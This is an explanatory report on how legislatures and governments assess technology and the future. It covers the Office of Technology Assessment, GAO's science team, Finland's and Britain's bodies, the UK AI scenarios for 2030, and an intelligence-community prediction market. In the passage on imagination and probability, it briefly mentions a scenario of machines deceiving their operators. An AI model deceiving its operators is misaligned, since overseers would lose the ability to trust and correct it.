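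The founders of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) wanted two things from it. Emilio Daddario, the congressman who first proposed the office, worried about the side effects of technology, especially on the environment. Many of his colleagues mainly wanted technical advice that did not come from the president's agencies, because the scientists who testified for a programme were often the ones who would spend the money. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, argues that this second motive mattered more. As a result, Congress kept tight control, and OTA answered committees' questions more than it gave early warnings.

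At the hearings, the economist Larry Ruff objected to technology assessment itself. He said that societies are too complex for any committee to determine the direct and derivative effects of technology, even past ones, and that Congress should charge polluters a fee instead. A fee works well once someone has identified a pollutant and can measure it, but it doesn't help identify the next one. Whoever sets the fee also still needs an estimate of the harm.

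OTA's governing board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, and its chair alternated between the two chambers. A study usually began with a request from a committee chair. The board or OTA's director could also start one, but ordinary members of Congress could not. Staff checked that interest in the subject was broad and bipartisan, and the board then approved or rejected the proposal.

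*The OTA Legacy*, the archive that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) published when it closed, describes how the agency carried out an assessment. OTA appointed a panel of experts and interested parties, which met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. OTA deliberately chose panellists with different views and did not require them to agree. Meanwhile, staff and contractors collected data, visited sites and held workshops. Outside experts reviewed the draft, and the board had to authorise its release. A full assessment took one to two years.

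OTA issued about 750 publications, including full assessments, background papers and workshop proceedings. By the end it had about 200 staff and a yearly budget of $21.3 million. Peter Blair, a former assistant director, explains in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that after its first assessment OTA stopped recommending policies and only set out the options and their likely consequences.

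### What Congress did with the studies

OTA's work clearly influenced several laws and proposed laws. In 1980 Congress was considering a bill to make explosives manufacturers add taggants, chemical markers that would help the police trace a bomb. The manufacturers called the idea costly and useless. OTA found that taggants could help investigators but raised real questions about safety and cost, and Congress dropped the requirement. The New Republic's *It’s Time to Bring Back Congress’s Nerd Squad* points out that legislators reached the outcome the manufacturers wanted, but without having to rely on the manufacturers' claims.

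Three years later the Reagan administration wanted to give more lie-detector tests to find out who was leaking secrets. OTA concluded that the machines register stress but cannot reliably show whether lying caused it. Congress suspended the plan and drew on the same findings when it passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which stops most private employers from using such tests.

In both cases OTA had to establish what a machine or a chemical could do at the time, which required little prediction. Its influence is easiest to document on questions of this kind. Its work on air pollution was closer to forecasting. In the late 1980s, as Congress debated the Clean Air Act, committee staff from both parties asked OTA to model how particular provisions would affect particular states. This gave them separate estimates for different versions of a bill, the kind of information Black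 had thought decision-makers needed most.

OTA also made a forecast when it studied whether the electricity industry could still function if Congress opened it to competition. It concluded that competition was technically workable if Congress introduced it carefully. Blair thinks events confirmed this. But California had blackouts and soaring prices in 2000 and 2001 after it opened its market, and the finding is consistent with that only because it included the word "carefully". Nobody can score a forecast if any failure can be attributed to how the policy was carried out.

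Some OTA studies proved useful years after they were finished. In a 1993 report, OTA warned that 100 kilograms of anthrax released over Washington in the right weather could kill up to three million people. Congress closed OTA in 1995, but members cited the report at a hearing in 2001, after someone mailed anthrax to senators and journalists.

In a 1990 survey, half of the congressional staff surveyed called OTA "very" useful and none called it "not useful". The survey didn't measure whether OTA's reports were right.

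Nobody appears to have checked systematically how well OTA anticipated later developments, although its archive contains more than 100,000 pages. This would be hard, because OTA described what might follow from each option and seldom gave a probability. Even its most disputed conclusion, its judgment in the 1980s that President Reagan's proposed shield against ballistic missiles would not work as its supporters claimed, is difficult to test. The United States never built that shield, but the end of the Cold War also removed much of the reason to try. A researcher could still collect the passages that name a development and a date, and compare them with what happened.

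The most relevant criticism of OTA came from a report for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. According to the Congressional Research Service, the report complained that OTA often failed to show how one technology could set off a series of later changes, or how seemingly unrelated technologies might interact. If that is right, OTA was weakest at analyzing second-order effects, which an ordinary expert witness was also least likely to do.

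Committees had little interest in giving up OTA staff time for long-range studies. OTA's second director, Russell Peterson, drew up a list of long-range priorities so that the office could anticipate events. Several committee chairs sat on the board, and they saw that every study from Peterson's list would use staff they wanted for their own requests. Peterson's effort failed, and his successor, Jack Gibbons, tried to divide the office's work between long-range studies and committee requests.

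### Why it closed

The Republicans who won control of Congress in 1994 had promised to cut Congress's own spending. Ron Packard, chair of the House subcommittee in charge of that budget, praised OTA's staff but argued that other agencies did the same work. The House voted to move OTA's functions to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate's appropriations committee objected that the two agencies worked so differently that a merger would damage the Service. Congress provided only enough money to shut OTA down, and the office closed on 29 September 1995.

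Critics also accused OTA of bias, especially over missile defence. The evidence is mixed. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wrote in 1984 that OTA's quality controls seemed as careful as those of its sister agencies, but accused it of trying to discredit the missile shield. Blair, who worked at OTA, denies that its missile defence study was partisan and doubts that the study was the main reason OTA closed.

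His own explanation is more convincing. OTA worked for committee chairs, so most other members had no reason to defend it, and the many new members in 1995 hardly knew what it was. Its reports often arrived after Congress had made its decision. OTA was also small enough to sacrifice, at about 1 per cent of Congress's budget, and closing it let the new majority claim to have abolished a whole agency.

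### The Government Accountability Office takes over

Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). In 2002, seven years after OTA closed, Congress began getting technology assessments from its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), starting with a study of fingerprint and face recognition at the borders. GAO published only 16 assessments between 2002 and April 2020. In 2019, at Congress's urging, GAO set up a separate science and technology team.

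That team grew from 49 people to a projected 175 in 2025, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). Between 2019 and 2025 it published 32 assessments, two of them on generative AI. It also introduced two-page briefings, which usually take three months to produce. In 2023 and 2024 GAO's experts commented on 17 draft bills for eight committees and five individual members, sometimes within a day. GAO cites these figures, which are self-reported and measure only output, as evidence that it has largely closed the gaps in advice that outside reviewers identified in 2019.

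Looking far ahead is still a small part of the work. In November 2024, GAO issued its first horizon-scanning paper, which looks for developments before they become urgent. It covered gene editing, manufacturing in space and biodegradable plastics. *GAO Unveils Framework to Assess AI Competitiveness* (Edwards, 2026) describes a recent GAO method for judging how the United States compares with other countries in AI. The method will help analysts measure the present state of the race more than trace its consequences.

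Unlike OTA, GAO routinely follows up its audits. It has reported that agencies had carried out 94 of the 210 recommendations its science team had made since 2019. It could follow up its technology assessments in the same way, by recording what it expected in each one and checking those expectations five years later.

The team's position is insecure despite its growth. GAO lost almost 200 employees after the budget fights of 2025, according to FedScoop's *GAO’s IT division has been ‘hard hit’ by departures*, and its acting head warned that some studies might start later. GAO still has no permanent head. *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller 2026) reports that for 2027 the House appropriations committee proposed cutting GAO's budget by 25 per cent, while Senate Republicans proposed raising it by nearly 6 per cent to $860 million. The dispute is mainly about GAO's findings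 that the White House broke budget laws, so a technology team inside an auditor can lose money because of a dispute unrelated to technology.

The team also has no law of its own because Congress built it up through instructions attached to budget bills. In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a congressional commission, published a draft bill, the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026*, that would make the team permanent. A companion draft, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026*, would create a science and technology adviser for Congress.

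### Attempts to bring OTA back

Congress could revive OTA simply by funding it, but has repeatedly declined to. The House voted $6 million in 2019, but the final budget left it out. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for the same sum, according to Capitol Hill Citizen (2025). That would be less than a fifth of OTA's 1995 budget, adjusted for inflation.

On 29 October 2026 Mark Takano, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a bill with three other members to revive OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* describes provisions that seem meant to address the reasons OTA closed. Any member could ask for help without the board's approval, and the office would have to answer within 14 days. The board would have to balance major studies between the parties as far as practicable and publish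 figures on whose requests the office had completed. The office would also scan for emerging trends.

The bill names no budget, as FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* notes, and it will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027. A small office that must answer 535 members within 14 days may also have no staff left for long studies, and would then lose its early-warning role faster than OTA did.

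### The House rule on forecasting

The House of Representatives already requires every standing committee except Appropriations to look ahead, under Rule X, clause 2(b). The House adopted the rule in October 1974 as part of a package of committee reforms. It originally required committees to "undertake" futures research and forecasting on the matters they handle. When the House rewrote its rules in 1999, it changed this to a duty to "review and study" future research and forecasting on a continuing basis. The rewrite was not meant to change the substance of the rules, but a committee can now claim to comply by reading someone else's forecast.

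Some members of Congress took the idea seriously at first. The Congressional Research Service set up a futures research group in the 1970s, and an informal caucus, the Congressional Clearinghouse on the Future, organised talks and published newsletters. In 1982 the House Energy and Commerce Committee published a study of early-warning systems for public issues. The caucus lost its official support in 1995, the year the Office of Technology Assessment closed.

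Committees show little sign of carrying out the duty today. Many hold hearings on new technologies where witnesses make predictions, but they would do this without the rule. The clause requires no document, sets no deadline, and assigns the work to no one in particular. By contrast, another part of Rule X requires most committees to write an oversight plan early in each Congress, so anyone can check whether they have. No public body counts how many committees produce forecasts, and the clause has not contributed to any well-known law.

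The House could give the duty practical effect by requiring committees to include a few forecasts with dates and probabilities in each oversight plan, and to report in the next plan how those forecasts turned out.

### Finland's Committee for the Future

Finland's parliament created a Committee for the Future in 1993, during a deep recession, and made it permanent in 2000. The committee has seventeen members of parliament and only a few support staff. Once every electoral term, the government must send parliament a report on the long-term future, and the committee drafts parliament's reply. It also assesses the effects of new technology and advises other committees when they ask.

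The most useful part of the design may be that ministers have to set out what they expect and then answer questions about it from politicians of all parties. But the committee does not normally handle bills, so it cannot amend a law whose side effects worry its members. *Encouraging a Longer Time Horizon* (2020), by the political scientists Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio, found that members valued the committee's cross-party discussions but that it had little direct influence on legislation.

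The committee has also come close to checking its past assessments retrospectively. In 2013 it published a list of 100 technologies that might transform society and rated how much each could matter. A 2016 follow-up traced how far those technologies had advanced, and a new list appeared in 2018. The ratings were not probabilities, so a Brier score can't be calculated for them, and one of the list's authors also wrote the follow-up. Even so, the committee has done more to review its past assessments than OTA or GAO has.

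The committee's best-known work on AI is a 2021 hearing at which members questioned GPT-3, an early large language model. The hearing gave them direct experience of the technology more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. No Finnish law is known to have resulted from the hearing.

A similar committee in Washington would face the usual resistance from existing committees. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker of the House in January 2027, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one to protect their own territory. Finland reduced this problem by giving its committee a subject but no control over other committees' bills, which is also why the committee has so little effect on those bills.

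### Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology

More than a dozen national legislatures get advice from offices modelled on OTA, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment*. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) is one of the longest-lived. In the 1980s, members of both houses saw such offices abroad and asked Margaret Thatcher's government to fund one. The government told them to first show that parliament needed it, so they raised private money and opened POST in 1989. Parliament took over the funding in 1993 and made the office permanent in 2001.

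POST has a small permanent staff, and doctoral students on placements of about three months write many of its briefings. A typical briefing is a few pages long. Its author reviews the research, interviews people from universities, industry, government and campaign groups, and sends the draft to outside reviewers. A board of outside scientists and members of both houses oversees the programme. POST makes no recommendations and cannot demand information or delay a bill.

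POST's recent work on AI includes an explainer in late 2023, a note on the policy implications in January 2024 and two notes on mental health care in 2025. Members use such notes to prepare for debates, and committees use them to plan inquiries. This influence is hard to trace, because a member who asks a minister a better question seldom explains where it came from. No well-documented case shows that a POST briefing changed a clause in an Act.

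Estonia's Foresight Act of 2016 created a Foresight Centre at the country's parliament to study long-term social and economic trends and write scenarios. The Centre covers more of what POST's short notes leave out, but its scenarios are as hard to score as OTA's options.

### How the designs compare

The five questions about who does the work, how, whether anyone checks it, whether it reaches decisions and whether the body lasts give these answers:

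| Body | Who must act | Method | Later checks | Reach | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | A named office, mostly at committee chairs' request | Long studies with panels and review | No systematic scoring | Clear effects on some laws, but many reports came late | 1972–1995 |
| GAO's science team | A named office without its own statute | Assessments, short briefings, advice on bills | Follows up audits but not assessments | Comments directly on draft bills | Assessments since 2002; budget in dispute |
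| House committees | Every standing committee except Appropriations | None specified | None | No known effect on a law | Rule in force since 1975 |
| Finland's committee | 17 members; the government must report each term | Hearings, studies and ratings | One list revisited | Parliament's reply to the government; little effect on bills | Since 1993 |
| POST | A small office under a board | Research reviews, interviews and outside review | No systematic scoring | Background for debates and inquiries | Since 1989 |

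The House rule has lasted longest, probably because it costs nothing and gives no particular person a duty. Among the offices, those with more influence seem to be at greater risk of closure. OTA made enemies by taking positions on whether expensive weapons would work. POST, whose short notes rarely threaten anyone's project, has survived governments of both main parties.

### Does a legislature need its own experts?

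Newt Gingrich, Speaker of the House when OTA closed, said that members could get scientific advice directly from scientists. Congress can also order studies from the National Academies, consult universities and question the executive branch, which employs far more specialists than any legislature could. Supporters of this view add that a permanent office duplicates the work of these sources and brings its own biases. A legislator who calls three professors may get an answer in a day, while OTA needed a year or more.

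Defenders of an in-house body reply that Congress already has more advice than it can use. Blair once told a congressman that he needed a house inspector, someone independent who could judge the quality of everything others had told him. In the taggant dispute, for example, the police, the manufacturers and the airports all knew something useful, but each also wanted a particular result. The National Academies are more neutral, but they usually work towards an agreed recommendation, while legislators often want to see the options and choose for themselves.

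The problem is worse with AI, because many of the people who understand it best work for the companies that Congress may regulate. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* describes how company briefings stand in for the expertise Congress lacks. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, more than four times what the House Democrats requested for a new OTA. Executive agencies also have an interest in what Congress hears, because they have programmes to defend, and this was the original reason for creating OTA.

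After the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed in 1995, Congress briefly ordered more studies from the National Academies, then returned to its earlier level. Outside advice therefore did not replace OTA's work, but this may also mean that members did not miss that work much. Nobody has compared the technology laws passed before and after the closure to see whether they got worse.

A new office would also need people in Congress with time to read its work. Committee staff numbers fell by 38 per cent between 1981 and 2015, according to a 2019 review that Congress commissioned from the National Academy of Public Administration. The academy recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and hiring science advisers for committees. It did not evaluate a revival of OTA, because Congress had spent almost two decades building up GAO instead.

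There is a strong case for some in-house capacity, because someone without a stake in the answer has to compare the claims of interested parties. The staff need not be large or have all the expertise. OTA brought in nearly 5,000 outside panellists and workshop participants a year, and its own staff decided what to ask them and how far to believe the answers.

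## What governments and agencies have: foresight units and scenarios

Many governments have set up foresight units to help ministers and civil servants examine a policy before it becomes a bill. These units can find weaknesses in a draft, and officials often say they value the units' work, but there is little evidence that it improves decisions. The units are also easy to close, and the United States shut two of the best known in 2025.

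### One pass through the method

A foresight unit usually begins with horizon scanning, a regular search for early signs of change in research papers, patents, company announcements and the news. Staff record each sign and what it might affect, then pick the developments that matter most to policy and have the least certain outcomes. They combine possible outcomes of these developments into scenarios, and officials test a draft policy against each one.

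Suppose a British department drafts a scheme that pays for six months of retraining for anyone who loses an office job to AI, funded by a small levy on wages. Its horizon-scanning staff notice that firms are advertising fewer junior jobs but not laying anyone off. Officials then test the draft against the five AI scenarios for 2030 that the Government Office for Science published in June 2026.

| Scenario | Labour market in 2030 | What happens to the scheme |
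|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI replaces only the most junior staff, or firms just hire fewer of them | Young people whom nobody hired have lost no job, so they do not qualify |
| Open Frontier | Exposed industries lay off junior staff and some managers, who mostly find work at lower pay | Many people apply, but their main loss is pay, which the scheme does not replace |
| Augmented Growth | Some jobs disappear, many new ones appear and unemployment is stable | It works as intended |
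| Transformation Economy | Only half of displaced workers find new jobs, and tax revenue from wages falls | Income from the levy falls as claims rise |
| Take-Off | Unemployment passes recession levels while the economy grows fast | The levy fails again, although profits are high enough to tax |

The draft works as intended in only one of the five scenarios. The department could open the scheme to people who cannot find a first job, and fund it partly from profits. It could also track junior vacancies and levy receipts, which would give early warning of the problems in the other four.

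### How the British scenarios were built, and how they differ

The Government Office for Science built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023, with help from more than 70 experts, and published it in April 2025. The team chose five factors that were both important and uncertain, and described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. The team then checked every outcome against every other, threw out combinations that made no sense and kept 13. The experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

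For the 2026 edition, the office rewrote the scenarios and the evidence behind them. It also made job displacement a sixth factor, because a country can use AI widely without losing many jobs. Each factor has a score from 1 to 5. A high score for access means many companies compete and good systems are cheap. A high score for security means AI does what its operators intend and misuse is limited.

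| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A score of 1 is the lowest the office thinks plausible for 2030, so even in the Slow Burn scenario, AI is substantially more capable than it was in mid-2026.

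Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are the most useful scenarios to compare because AI is equally capable in both. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and firms mainly use AI to produce more. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly the whole market, and most firms automate many jobs that people could do remotely. Falling wages then reduce consumer spending, which cancels almost all the growth AI would have brought, and much of the profit leaves Britain. Even with a perfect forecast of AI's abilities, a minister would not know which of these economies to expect, because they differ in how firms, governments and customers respond.

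The experts voted for a varied set of scenarios rather than the most likely ones, so a policy that succeeds in three of the five does not have a 60 per cent chance of success. The office also left out anything the British government might do, so that departments could test their policies against a neutral background. This is sensible, but it removes important second-order effects. In Transformation Economy, for example, there are large protests and populist parties campaign against AI, but the British government does not respond.

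The dates may also be too late. The office reports that the longest software task AI could complete about half the time grew from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a doubling about every three months, although an annex gives a doubling time of about seven. In the two scenarios where progress simply continues, AI can do tasks by 2030 that would take an experienced person a month or longer. If task length kept doubling every seven months from 12 hours, it would reach a working month of about 170 hours in 2028. If it doubled every three months, it would get there early in 2027. The office warns that software tasks are tidier than most work and that it did not extrapolate from any single measure. Even so, a department should check whether its plans would still work if one of these scenarios arrived two years early.

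The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the scenarios. It assumed that AI would be highly capable, so it kept only the three scenarios in which that is true and extended them further into the future. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and AI companies, and used their answers to improve the scenarios. Dropping the two slower scenarios saved work, but the remaining ones don't cover what would go wrong if AI progress fell short of expectations. For example, a hospital that trained fewer radiologists because it expected AI to read the scans would then have too few.

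The office says that departments have widely used its scenarios to test policies and that the scenarios are in regular demand. Neither the office nor the health department's account names a policy that changed as a result. Some changes may have gone unrecorded, since a minister who drops a weak proposal has no reason to announce it.

### Singapore and Finland

Singapore runs its foresight from the centre of government. The defence ministry adopted scenario planning from the oil company Shell in the 1980s, and the practice later spread to the Prime Minister's Office. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the government added a computer-assisted programme for horizon scanning and risk assessment. The Centre for Strategic Futures, created in 2009, now belongs to the part of the Prime Minister's Office that coordinates strategy across ministries. It trains officials and works with ministry planners,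 so its ideas can easily reach the people who make decisions.

Finland spreads foresight work among many bodies. The Prime Minister's Office coordinates the government's report on the future, and parliament's Committee for the Future responds to it. Ministries write their own reviews of coming changes, and a national network connects them with regions, universities and businesses. Sitra, a public fund that answers to parliament, publishes studies of long-term trends. More people can challenge the government's assumptions in Finland than in Singapore, but no single office is responsible for making sure that anyone acts on the results.

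Singapore's foresight unit has never gone through a change of ruling party, because the same party has governed since 1959. Finland's system has continued through several changes of government, but Petteri Orpo's government, which took office in 2023, cut the joint budget that ministries used to commission research for their decisions, including studies of the future. The government still produces its report to parliament, but ministries have less money to investigate the questions it raises.

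Admirers often cite both countries as models. Most published accounts of Singapore's system come from current or former officials, who know it well but have an interest in its reputation. Neither government regularly publishes comparisons between what its foresight work led it to expect and what happened.

### Global Trends and the Office of Net Assessment

From 1997 the National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range assessments for the American government, published a report called *Global Trends* about every four years. Each edition covered forces that might shape the world over the next 15 to 20 years, usually with several scenarios. The 2008 edition described a respiratory pandemic that might start in a crowded part of China or South-East Asia before 2025, but gave no probability.

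On 20 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced a reorganisation of her office (ODNI). According to ODNI's *Fact Sheet*, she eliminated the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote *Global Trends*, after her team reviewed a draft of the 2025 edition and concluded that it broke professional standards of analysis and promoted a political agenda opposed to the president's priorities. Former officials instead told The New York Times that the report's material on the threat of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. ODNI did not publish the draft, so outsiders cannot judge its quality.

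The closure was part of a much larger reduction in ODNI's staff. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reports that ODNI had nearly 2,000 employees in February 2025 and would have about 1,300 after the reorganisation. However, saving money seems to have been a minor reason for closing the Strategic Futures Group. The fact sheet gives estimated yearly savings of between $7 million and $40 million for cutting back each of four other bodies, but no figure for this one. In September 2026 ODNI was still listing the elimination of "politicized offices" among its achievements.

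As part of the reorganisation, ODNI also told IARPA, which had run the forecasting tournament won by the Good Judgment Project, to look for solutions to near-term problems instead of investing in long-term concepts.

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment compared American military strength with that of rivals and studied how the balance might shift. Its founder, Andrew Marshall, ran it from 1973 until 2015. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), it had about a dozen staff and cost $10 million to $20 million a year, at most about 0.002 per cent of the Pentagon's budget.

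Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, closed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment by administrative order on 13 March 2025. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in his memo he also asked for a plan, due within 30 days, to rebuild the office in line with his priorities. Nearly 17 months later, an official Department of Defense (2026) list of senior posts still showed the office's director as an abolished position and named no successor.

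People arguing about the office's value have had little evidence to check. CNAS (2025), a think tank that defended the office, credits it with foreseeing China's military challenge and the return of rivalry between great powers several decades ahead. But the office produced countless studies, many of them highly classified and some seen by only one or two readers, so no one can count its failures and weigh them against the successes its supporters cite. Senator Chuck Grassley called the office wasteful and ineffective, and other critics complained that it neglected the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan in favour of distant threats. The second complaint is weak because the office was created to think about the distant future.

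The office's influence also varied with the secretary of defense. Donald Rumsfeld relied heavily on Marshall in the early 2000s while developing faster ways of fighting with precision weapons. A unit that depends on one leader's trust can lose its influence when that leader is replaced.

### What evaluations have found

Finding out whether a foresight unit improved a decision is much harder than confirming that the unit exists or asking officials whether they like it, because someone has to know what the government would have done without the unit.

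In 2021 the British government commissioned the School of International Futures, a non-profit, to compare foresight in eight countries, including Singapore, Finland and Canada. Using published work and interviews, the researchers described what the stronger systems had in common, such as support from senior leaders, but found limited evidence of impact. Their method could not have produced much such evidence, because they studied countries already known for foresight and had no comparison group of governments that do little of it. Support from leaders may also be just as common where foresight has failed.

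A 2013 review for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, collected existing evaluations of programmes that try to identify promising technologies. It found few, and these relied largely on surveys and interviews with participants. The evidence that the programmes had created new contacts among researchers, companies and officials was stronger than the evidence that they had changed policy. These contacts may be worth having, but participants are poor judges of whether an exercise they spent months on was worthwhile.

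Japan has done more to check the accuracy of its forecasts. Since 1971, government surveys have asked experts when particular technologies would arrive, and researchers have later compared the answers with what happened. Roughly two-thirds of the developments in the early surveys came about at least partly. That figure is generous because it counts partial successes, and the surveys' accuracy does not show that they helped any ministry spend its money better.

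A 2023 working paper by staff at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, drew on governments' experience and concluded that good foresight studies often fail to influence decisions. It proposed a framework for connecting foresight to decision-making, based on expert advice, but did not test whether that advice works. The OECD has since helped countries including Lithuania, Italy and Malta build their foresight capacity. This later work shows what officials can learn to do and which procedures they adopt, but it does not compare the policies they make afterwards with those they would have made without the help.

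A government could get better evidence on whether scenario testing improves policy at modest cost. It could take forty draft policies, choose twenty at random for scenario testing, and give the rest the same number of hours of ordinary review. Outside reviewers who did not know which drafts were which would judge how much each had improved and, five years later, check which policies had needed urgent changes. A trial of forty policies might detect a large benefit, but not a small one.

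### Imagination and probability

A commentary from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, objects that fictional scenarios replace probability with imagination. A vivid account of machines deceiving their operators may hold a minister's attention better than a dull one of falling tax revenue, even if the fall in revenue is ten times as likely.

Experimental evidence supports this worry. Tetlock asked some of the political experts he studied to work through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. After imagining how each outcome might come about, they judged many of the outcomes more likely. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes then added up to well over 100 per cent. The experts most open to competing ideas, who were usually the better forecasters, were affected most.

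Defenders reply that scenarios are meant to expose assumptions, not to forecast. In the retraining example, the department had assumed that wages would hold up while people lost their jobs. Officials could see that a levy on wages would bring in less just as claims rose, without knowing how likely the Transformation Economy scenario was. Scenarios can also correct overconfidence. In experiments published in 1993, the decision researcher Paul Schoemaker found that business students often gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after writing scenarios. Since people's ranges are usually too narrow, this is often an improvement, though Tetlock's result shows that the same exercise can push people too far.

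The defence is convincing when a department wants to find a weakness, but not when it has to decide how much to spend on fixing it. Suppose redesigning the retraining scheme would cost £100 million and would save £1 billion if mass unemployment arrived. The redesign is worthwhile only if the chance of mass unemployment is above 10 per cent. The department cannot estimate that chance by asking how likely the Transformation Economy scenario is, because the office expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios, and nobody could later say whether that one had come true.

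It can, however, ask forecasters how likely British unemployment is to exceed 8 per cent in some month before the end of 2030. In its guidance, the office already tells departments to work out what they would measure to know which future was approaching. If departments attached a threshold, a date and a probability to each measure, a foresight unit would build up a record that others could check.

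## Why accurate forecasts and early warnings go unused

Between 2010 and 2020, American intelligence agencies tried to build a record of forecasts. Thousands of their staff estimated the probability that specific events would happen by set dates, but the people who wrote reports for policymakers hardly ever used the results. Elected governments have also failed to act on their own published warnings, and the most damaging failure came before the 2020 pandemic. Officials and politicians often had little to gain by acting on what they knew, and more accurate forecasts would not have changed that.

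### The Intelligence Community Prediction Market

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date. If it trades at 60 cents, the market's forecast is about 60 per cent. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up.

In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency developed a prediction market on geopolitical events, but closed it the same year after a controversy about people betting on national security (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, 2022). In 2010 ODNI and IARPA opened the Intelligence Community Prediction Market on the intelligence agencies' classified network. Its users traded points instead of money, to avoid conflicts of interest. About 4,300 people made an estimated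 190,000 forecasts.

*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) examined what became of these forecasts. One interviewee guessed that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had cited the market over its whole life. Even the higher figure means only one report for every 9,500 forecasts.

The market also never had a permanent operator. The National Intelligence Council agreed to run it, then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that their job was to develop new methods, not to operate finished ones. Nobody else took over, and its funding ran out in 2020.

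### Was the market more accurate?

The market was neglected despite forecasting well. Two researchers compared it with 41 intelligence reports that teams of leading specialists wrote on sensitive subjects from 2012 to 2014. The researchers turned passages from the reports into 99 questions and posted them on the market. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so the researchers asked five experienced analysts to read them and estimate the probability they implied for each question. On average, the market's probabilities were 11.4 percentage points closer to what happened than the analysts' estimates.

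Newer information does not seem to explain the market's lead. Its questions usually opened at least a month after a report came out, but the lead was no larger for older reports, and it remained when the readers adjusted their estimates for recent events.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, raised a more serious problem. Before opening a report, each reader had to give a personal forecast on the same question. Mandel doubted that anyone could then put that number aside and extract a different one from pages of prose. Readers who forecast well themselves also inferred accurate forecasts from the reports, and across the five readers the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.98. His reanalysis gives these Brier scores, where lower is better:

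| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| What readers thought the report implied | 0.252 |
| The same, adjusted for later news | 0.238 |
| Readers' own, after reading the report | 0.150 |

Before reading the reports, the five analysts, each working alone, made forecasts about as accurate as the prediction market's. They scored better than the market afterwards, although chance could explain that difference. Mandel also points out that market users chose which questions to answer and when, a freedom that analysts who write intelligence reports don't have. He wants agencies to give the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way, and then compare the answers.

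The original study therefore cannot show that the market had better judgement than the specialists. It is stronger evidence that the reports communicated forecasts poorly. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two people answered, their readings of the same report differed by 50 percentage points or more. Policymakers have to interpret the same prose, usually in less time. In 2015 ODNI tried to reduce the confusion by tying standard words to ranges of probability, but "likely" still covers 55 to 80 per cent.

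### What insiders thought went wrong

Between June 2021 and May 2022, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, from regional analysts to a former National Security Advisor. They sorted the answers under five possible obstacles, and an answer could count towards more than one.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | 15 |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest | 56% | 14 |
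| Doubts about, or ignorance of, accuracy | 48% | 12 |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | 2 |
| Methods that people could not follow | 8% | 2 |

Bureaucratic politics mostly meant that analysts had no professional reason to consult the prediction market and no office was responsible for making them use it. Some analysts had reasons to avoid it, because it gave junior and senior analysts' opinions equal weight and a record of probabilities would show managers which analysts had been wrong. One analyst had assumed that the market's users were bored colleagues without enough real work.

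Several people described a lack of interest among policymakers, who saw the forecasts as mildly interesting and never got round to them. Most thought one powerful supporter could fix this. If an under-secretary demanded to see the crowd's estimate, or the president's daily briefing included one, analysts would start supplying it. This suggests that the first two obstacles are closely connected, since careers in an agency depend on what its most senior readers want.

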